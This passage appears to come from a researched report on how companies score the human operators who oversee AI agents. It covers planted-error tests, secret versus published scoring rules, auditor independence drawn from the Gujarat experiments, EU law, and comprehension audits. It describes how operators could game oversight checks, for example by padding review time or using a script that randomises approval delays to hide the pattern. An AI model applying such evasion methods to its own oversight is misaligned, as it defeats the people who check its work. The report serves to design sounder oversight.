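Here λ is how burdensome the harder check is for the operator relative to the easier one, r measures how much she dislikes risk, and β is the bonus for each unit of the check that counts. Suppose the harder check is 20 per cent more burdensome (λ = 1.2) and the bonus is 1. If r is 1, she gives 71 per cent of her effort to the easier check. If r is 4, she gives it 55 per cent. But if r is below about 0.4, she takes the gamble and puts everything into the easier check, as she would under a published rule.

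The coin toss works on people who dislike uncertain pay, so the employer has to pay them more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published rule is better if the employer already knows which task each worker prefers, if workers hardly mind risk, or if the employer doesn't much need a balance between the tasks. The secret rule does best when workers only mildly prefer one task and strongly dislike risk, and the employer highly values balance. The secret rule also does better if the measurements contain little random error, or if the errors in the two measurements tend to move together.

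AI oversight meets some of these conditions. A company usually needs its operators to look for several kinds of error, and operators know better than their managers which checks they find tedious. But a catch rate based on 20 planted errors a month already varies a lot by chance, which weakens the case for adding a coin toss.

Another problem is that the model assumes effort on either task is useful. If the coin decides whether review time or the override rate counts, a cautious operator will protect herself by padding both. The *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, an example from Ederer and colleagues, has the same weakness. Some schools created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures, and others cut full-time places to raise the typical entrance score. A school that didn't know the weights might well have done both. Hiding which errors the company plants can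 make operators check more widely, but if the company hides which easily padded indicator it counts, they will mostly pad more of them.

### A public rule with a low weight

A company can also discourage gaming without any secrecy, by publishing a rule that gives operators little reason to game it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people can manipulate. In their model, the number that the company records is

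x = η + mβγ

Suppose x is an operator's recorded review time and η is the time the operator would take if nobody scored it. The company wants to know η because it was associated with careful checking in the old logs. The operator's willingness to pad the time is γ, the ease of padding for everyone is m, and the weight the company gives x is β. A higher β leads to more padding, and because some operators pad more than others, it also makes x a less reliable guide to η.

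In the paper's worked example, η and γ vary equally between people and are unrelated, and m is 1. Based on old logs from before anyone padded, the company would choose a weight of 1. Once it uses this weight, padding makes the average squared error in its estimates as large as if it had ignored review time and given everyone the same score.

If the company keeps recalculating the weight from new data and operators keep adjusting, the weight settles at about 0.68, where the company's rule is the best fit to the data that the rule produces. The average squared error is then 0.32, compared with 1 before. The company can reduce the error further, to 0.29, by committing to a weight of 0.59. This works because lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes the rule fit the data only very slightly worse, but reduces padding enough to make the data noticeably more informative.

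The commitment is hard to keep because the latest data will appear to support raising the weight. With the weight at 0.59, operators pad less, so an analyst who studies the new records will find that a weight of 0.74 fits them best. The company will seem to be wasting good information, but if it raises the weight, the padding will come back.

The best weight falls further as padding gets easier. Doubling m in the example lowers it to about 0.42, and it approaches zero as padding becomes effortless. Leaving a prompt open takes almost no effort, so review time should have a very low weight in any score that affects operators, even if it was a good predictor of errors before it became part of a score. In the model, padding distorts the data but does no other harm. If it also distracts operators from the invoices, the company has another reason to keep the weight low.

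Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, so its exact figures are no guide to a real score. Unlike secrecy, their approach works when operators know the rule, so the company doesn't have to worry about leaks, and operators can see for themselves that padding gains them little.

### What operators lose under a secret rule

Secrecy can be unfair to an operator who works well. Someone who concentrates on account numbers, because she believes they matter most, may get a poor score in a month when the company happens to count wrong amounts. Suppose she catches 90 per cent of wrong account numbers and 50 per cent of wrong amounts, and the company tosses a coin each month to decide which to count. Her monthly score will be either 90 or 50, but her average over a year will usually land within about six points of 70. A manager who acts on one month's score may therefore punish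 her for bad luck.

She also needs information to challenge a scoring mistake. The company might have counted her rejection of a wrong invoice as a false alarm, or planted an "error" that a reasonable person would accept. She can point this out only if she knows that false alarms count and can see the decisions behind her score. A secret rule also makes it harder for operators to notice if the company uses the data for other purposes, the risk that Mitchell and colleagues raise.

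Operators also learn from the rule what the company cares about. If a wrong account number usually loses the whole payment, while a wrong amount is easy to recover, operators should know this even if no test covers it. If a company hides its priorities to prevent gaming, careful operators may work hard on the less important errors.

The EDPS generally favours openness. It wants organisations to be transparent about how they sample decisions for review, and wants workers' representatives to have a say in the design of AI systems. It also describes proposals by the legal scholar Johann Laux for institutions to publish how their human oversight works and the results of testing it. The same guidance praises threat image projection for its unpredictability, which is compatible with openness because an organisation can publish its testing methods without revealing upcoming tests.

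No study appears to have measured how much trust AI overseers lose when the scoring rule is secret. In research on electronic monitoring, workers had better attitudes where employers monitored them openly, which suggests that secrecy does reduce trust. Because the size of this loss is unknown, a company that argues the benefits of secrecy outweigh it is guessing.

### What European law requires

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company can keep secret from its operators. It applies to any log that links reviews to an identifiable operator. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to tell operators why it is processing their data, on what legal basis, who will receive the data and how long the company will keep it. Article 15 gives operators a right to a copy of their data, which would normally include their scores.

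This right doesn't extend to the test itself. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data but the exam questions were not. By analogy, an operator could probably ask how she had answered the planted invoices, but couldn't demand the collection that next month's tests will come from.

Stricter rules apply if software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as dismissing an operator whose score falls below a threshold. Article 22 allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, and in most of these cases the operator can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the court held that this requires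 an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

Under the AI Act, a system that scores operators can itself be high-risk. Annex III lists AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to decide on promotion and dismissal. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile individuals, and scoring a person's performance at work is a form of profiling. A company that used AI to score its overseers would therefore have to arrange human oversight of the scoring system too.

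The Act covers scoring software only if the software counts as AI. The main criterion in the Act's definition is a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would probably cover a model that learns from logs which operators are inattentive, but not a spreadsheet that multiplies three indicators by fixed weights, even though the spreadsheet could have the same effect on someone's career.

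Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The Digital Omnibus delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, but the GDPR already applies.

Some workers have stronger rights. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires platforms such as delivery apps to disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions and the relative importance of each. That comes close to a right to know the weights, but the directive doesn't cover an ordinary finance department. In Germany, works councils have a right of co-determination when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. None of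 these rules appears to require a company to reveal in advance which items in the queue are tests.

### A public programme with unpredictable tests

A company can therefore tell operators about the programme and the scoring rule, and withhold only what would let them pass a test without checking properly. The table shows one way to divide the information.

| Information | When operators get it | Reason |
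|---|---|---|
| What the software records, why, and who sees it | Before scoring starts | The law generally requires it, and operators can object to misuse. |
| The indicators, their weights and what depends on the score | Before scoring starts | Operators could work out fixed weights anyway, and need them to contest a score. |
| The kinds of error that do the most harm | Before scoring starts | Operators should look for these whether or not a test covers them. |
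| Which other kinds of error the company will plant this month | At the end of the month | Operators have a reason to look for all of them. |
| Which items are tests | After the operator has answered | Operators can learn from a miss and dispute a bad test. |

The tests also have to be unpredictable. If the company plants exactly one error a week and an operator finds it on Tuesday, she can relax until Monday. The software should instead give every item the same small chance of being a test, however recently the last one appeared. A few operators will then get two tests in an hour, and others none for a week, but nobody can use the time since the last test to predict the next one.

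Operators may suspect that a manager chose this month's errors to catch out a particular person. Ederer and colleagues found in an earlier version of their work that an employer gains at least as much by choosing which task to reward after seeing the results as by tossing a coin in advance. The employer in their model has no favourites, but a real manager with that choice could reward a friend. It is therefore better to have a computer choose at random beforehand, leave the result with someone outside the department and publish it at the end of the month.

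Lazear's example suggests what to announce and what to leave to chance. Suppose the company always tests the two most harmful kinds of error and says so, then draws three more at random from the remaining eight. The operator loses 4 for missing a tested kind and 1 for each check she makes. She will check for the two announced kinds, and also for the other eight, because neglecting any one of them would lose her 1.5 on average.

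If she gets so tired that the effort of each check rises to 2.5, she will stop looking for the eight less harmful kinds but will still look for the two most harmful. If the company had instead drawn all five kinds in secret from the ten, she would lose only 2 on average by neglecting any one kind, so she would check for nothing. Announcing the two most harmful kinds therefore keeps tired operators checking for them, and drawing the rest at random still gets operators to check more widely when they aren't tired.

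This mixed rule requires tests on five kinds of error, while a completely secret rule could get a fresh operator to check everything with tests on only three. No known trial has compared open, secret and mixed rules among people who oversee AI, so a company can't tell in advance whether the extra tests are worth it. It could find out by randomly assigning the rules to teams, then having auditors count the real errors each team let through. Comparing the teams' scores wouldn't settle the question, because a team that knows more about the rule may score higher without checking any better.

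## Who runs the tests and what depends on the score

Auditors can count the real errors that a team lets through, but the count is useful only if the auditors report it truthfully. At American airports, local teams recorded better results for screeners than teams from headquarters did. The person who tests a company's operators may also work for a manager who wants good results, or hope to be hired again by that manager.

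### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

The best experimental evidence on independent testing comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but it considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

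*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

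The colleges also repeated some readings at plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29 in 100 audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new system, that number fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly five in 100.

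Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few old-system plants with extreme readings. Capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give reasons to believe the readings are genuine.

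### What Gujarat can and can't explain

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, which is plausible but which the experiment didn't test. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a bribe, and repeat readings would achieve little if auditors still won business by being lenient.

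Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining. Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat readings mattered by themselves. Firms that had recently had a reading repeated at an old-system plant reported more accurately at old-system plants, although their fees there hadn't changed.

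Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence. The dishonest auditors in Gujarat were outsiders, but they depended on the plants for their income, and nobody checked their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar risk at AI companies. Internal auditors may face pressure not to delay a release, while external ones may rely on the company for revenue or for access to its models. The strongest safeguard the paper suggests is a mandatory external audit by an auditor the company can't choose.

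In the finance department, the manager whose team is being tested shouldn't choose who plants the errors or who rechecks the approvals. Another department could pay a pool of testers, assign them at random and have someone repeat a fifth of their judgements. Some disagreement would be innocent, because two honest people may reasonably differ over whether an operator should have queried a payment, even though they should get similar pollution readings with the same instrument.

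### Making less depend on the score

According to Campbell's law, the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure it comes under. One remedy is therefore to make less depend on the indicator. For example, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a rotation or retraining.

Low stakes can stop reluctant people from gaming a score. In the earlier example, padding raised an operator's composite score by 26 points. Suppose she would pad it only for more than 50 euros, because she dislikes deceiving her employer and might get caught. If each point earns her one euro, she leaves the score alone, but at five euros a point she pads it. For an operator without that reluctance, a smaller bonus reduces padding and useful effort in the same proportion, as in the model Gibbons describes.

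Bad luck also does less harm when the stakes are low. An operator who reviews 50 actions a day, with planted errors in 2.9 per cent of them, will face about seven planted errors a week. If she catches 60 per cent, she will miss about three. A company can reasonably offer her a break after each miss, because an unnecessary break takes only a few minutes, but it would need far more evidence to dismiss her.

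A seemingly mild consequence may still matter to the people it affects. Retraining can embarrass the operator, and her manager has to cover her work while the queue grows. If the consequence is a break, a tired operator who recognises a planted error may let it through on purpose to get one. If operators expect the data to end up in their appraisals, they will treat the score as important from the first day, whatever the company has promised.

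### People who do only the minimum

Control can also reduce effort by offending people who would have worked well without it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one participant, the agent, 120 points. The agent could pass any number of them to a second participant, the principal, who received double. The principal could leave the choice free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

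Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, although a minimum should help the principal if the agent is purely selfish and would give nothing unless forced. With a minimum of 5 or 10 points, principals received less on average than when they left the choice free, and with 20 points they received about the same. Many of the agents who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

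Later experiments suggest that this problem is real but usually smaller. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times for a 2012 paper. They found hidden costs again, but the costs were seldom large enough to make control backfire. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic reported in 2011 that the costs were lower when the control didn't single out one person, or when it protected something that already belonged to the principal.

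A company that tests all its operators to protect its own money meets both conditions. A minimum catch rate could still discourage an operator who used to compare every account number, if she concludes that 55 per cent is all the company wants. The experiments were short laboratory games for small sums, and none involved people who check machines, so the size of the effect in AI oversight is unknown.

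### Scores that nobody acts on

The opposite worry is that people will ignore a score if nothing depends on it. The best evidence for this also comes from Gujarat, where the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy a year after the other changes. When the payments started, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Duflo and colleagues interpret the increase as more honest reporting, because auditors had been reporting too little pollution.

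This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the payments. They had to assume that nothing else changed for one group at the start of the second year. They also had no repeat readings from old-system plants in the first year, so they could compare only what the auditors reported.

The first year is also evidence against the claim that people always ignore a score without consequences. The researchers had announced no penalty for inaccurate readings, yet auditors under the new system already reported more pollution than those under the old one. But the auditors under the new system also had higher fees to protect and may have expected inaccurate auditors to lose future work.

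Higher pay may reduce corruption most when someone is also checking. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

The Gujarat result is consistent with Campbell's law because the auditors' pay depended on something they couldn't easily manipulate. They didn't know which readings the colleges would repeat and couldn't see the results beforehand. An operator, by contrast, can lengthen their review time by waiting. A company therefore has a better case for rewarding the results of blind rechecks on real payments than for rewarding review time.

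Even the Gujarat formula had a possible loophole. It averaged the differences between the two sets of readings across pollutants, so a reading too high for one pollutant could cancel out one too low for another. Duflo and colleagues don't report that any auditor exploited this.

### A second measure and the gap

A company can test a score by comparing it to a second measure that the operator can't influence. Suppose an auditor checks a sample of the AI agent's payments before any operator sees them and finds that two per cent are wrong. An operator catches 90 per cent of the planted errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate, an auditor who rechecks 2,000 of her approvals should find about four bad payments. If the auditor finds 16, she is probably catching only about 60 per cent of the real errors.

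The 30-percentage-point gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove gaming. She may have learned to recognise the planted errors, or they may be easier to find than the real ones. The auditor may also be stricter than the people who set the tests. A trial with reviewers who haven't seen the planted errors before would show whether those errors are too easy.

### Traces that gaming leaves in the data

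Gaming can also leave patterns within a single set of records. Under the old system in Gujarat, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. An invented reading just under the limit saved an auditor the work of measuring, and presumably attracted less attention than a very low one.

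This kind of bunching can have innocent causes. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to meet the limit, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. Under either explanation, the colleges' readings would have bunched in the same place. They didn't, which rules out both.

Review times that cluster just above a minute are a similar sign of gaming, unless the software disables the approve button for the first minute. An operator could hide the pattern with a script that waits a random time between one and two minutes before approving.

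In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools, where low test scores could lead to pupils being held back and schools being put on probation. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained unlikely patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least four to five per cent of primary school classrooms each year, and found more cheating when the incentives were stronger.

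Chicago's school authorities then retested some of the suspicious classes under closer supervision. Those classes lost most of their gains, whereas classes with large gains but no suspicious answers mostly kept theirs. If a team's catch rate suddenly improves, a company could similarly retest the team with new planted errors from an outside tester. Without the retest, it might punish operators who had got better at their job.

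### Looking back at defects that passed

Some mistakes are found only after an operator has approved the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" for companies that use AI in their own research and development. A company would randomly sample AI-produced work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how severe they were and whether they were found during the review, before the work was used or afterwards.

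The company would then report the share of items with defects and how long people took to find them, grouped by severity. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and many items are produced partly by AI and partly by people. Companies may also be reluctant to publish figures that make their oversight look bad.

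People can't rehearse for a retrospective as they would for an exam, because the company draws the sample after they have made their decisions, and the defects are real. But a team could influence the records by fixing a defect without reporting it, describing it as minor or claiming that a person had written the faulty part.

A manager can raise the score more simply by checking less thoroughly for errors that reviewers missed. Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors, reviewers catch 12 of them and later checks find six of the remaining eight. The company will estimate that reviewers caught 12 out of 18, or 67 per cent. If it cuts the later checks so that they find only four, the estimate rises to 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent, although the true figure is 60 per cent in both cases.

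Recent work also tends to look better than old work because people have had less time to find its defects. To compare two quarters fairly, a company should count only defects found within a fixed period after approval, such as six months, and put equal effort into finding them in both quarters. By the end of that period, the AI system and the reviewers may have changed, which is why Bodkin and colleagues call such measures lagging.

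### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether people understand AI-assisted research before its defects appear. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people at short notice to a meeting that resembles an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

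The team passes if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one person can answer adequately. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the industry understands. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything.

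At least some audits should be random. If each audit has a probability f of revealing a failure, the chance that n audits reveal at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each audit has a 25 per cent chance of finding a failure, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per audit is 5 per cent, the company needs 90 audits to reach the same 99 per cent. If people could hide half of their failures by cramming, a 25 per cent chance per audit would fall to 12.5 per cent, and the company would need 35 audits instead of 17.

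Bodkin and colleagues expect some people to cram or get answers from AI. Short notice leaves less time for either, and unplanned follow-up questions can expose a memorised answer. The auditors also look for records from the time of the approval to learn what people understood then.

Teams can still prepare by learning which questions auditors like to ask, as Facebook's moderators could learn how their auditors judged difficult posts. They could also have an AI system write a detailed record of each decision, which would look like evidence of understanding. Because one person can answer every question for the whole team, a department could appoint someone to study everything while the others approve work they haven't read. Auditors can make this harder by demanding that other contributors attend.

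An overseer who passes the audit honestly can explain a program but may still miss an error in it at the end of a long day. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the audit tests epistemic access more than self-control.

Bodkin and colleagues want the audits to be blameless, meaning that a failure shouldn't lead to discipline or a worse performance review. But a paused release can be very expensive, so managers will care a great deal about the result and may still pressure their staff.

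Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with about 22 audits, which would take auditors roughly 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. The pilot would test whether auditors agree with one another in at least 90 per cent of their ratings. But it wouldn't require the company to pause anything after a failure, so teams would have little reason to cram. A good result would be weak evidence of how the audits would work once releases depended on them.

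### When managers answer for the cross-check

People can also game a cross-check once they are judged by it. The airport security agency began judging local directors by the gap between local and headquarters test results, and a director can close that gap by spoiling the headquarters tests. The finance manager could do something similar if her bonus depended on the gap between the 90 per cent score for planted errors and the 60 per cent score for real ones.

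She could make the planted errors harder to spot until the operators caught only 60 per cent of them, which would make the score more accurate. Or she could persuade the auditor to recheck only small, routine payments, which contain fewer errors. The auditor would then find fewer bad approvals, and the estimated catch rate for real errors would rise towards 90 per cent. Either change would close the gap between the score and the estimate, but the operators would still approve as many bad payments as before.

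A second auditor who checks the first helps only if the second has less reason to distort the results. The engineering colleges in Gujarat never audited this class of plant, so they had no clients there to please. When the colleges repeated readings at the old-system plants, the researchers didn't warn the auditors, pass the readings to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. Nobody therefore had much reason to distort these readings, which were the best evidence of how false the old reports were.

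A company could similarly set aside a small random sample of approvals and have outsiders recheck it. It would use the results to decide whether its scoring programme works, never to judge a particular operator or manager. This would require some restraint, because a manager with poor results would be an obvious person to blame.

Tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that measurement can change behaviour even when nothing depends on the result. Auditors at old-system plants seem to have become more accurate after a recent repeat reading. A company has an advantage here, because an outsider can recheck a payment from the records without the operator knowing which payment was checked.
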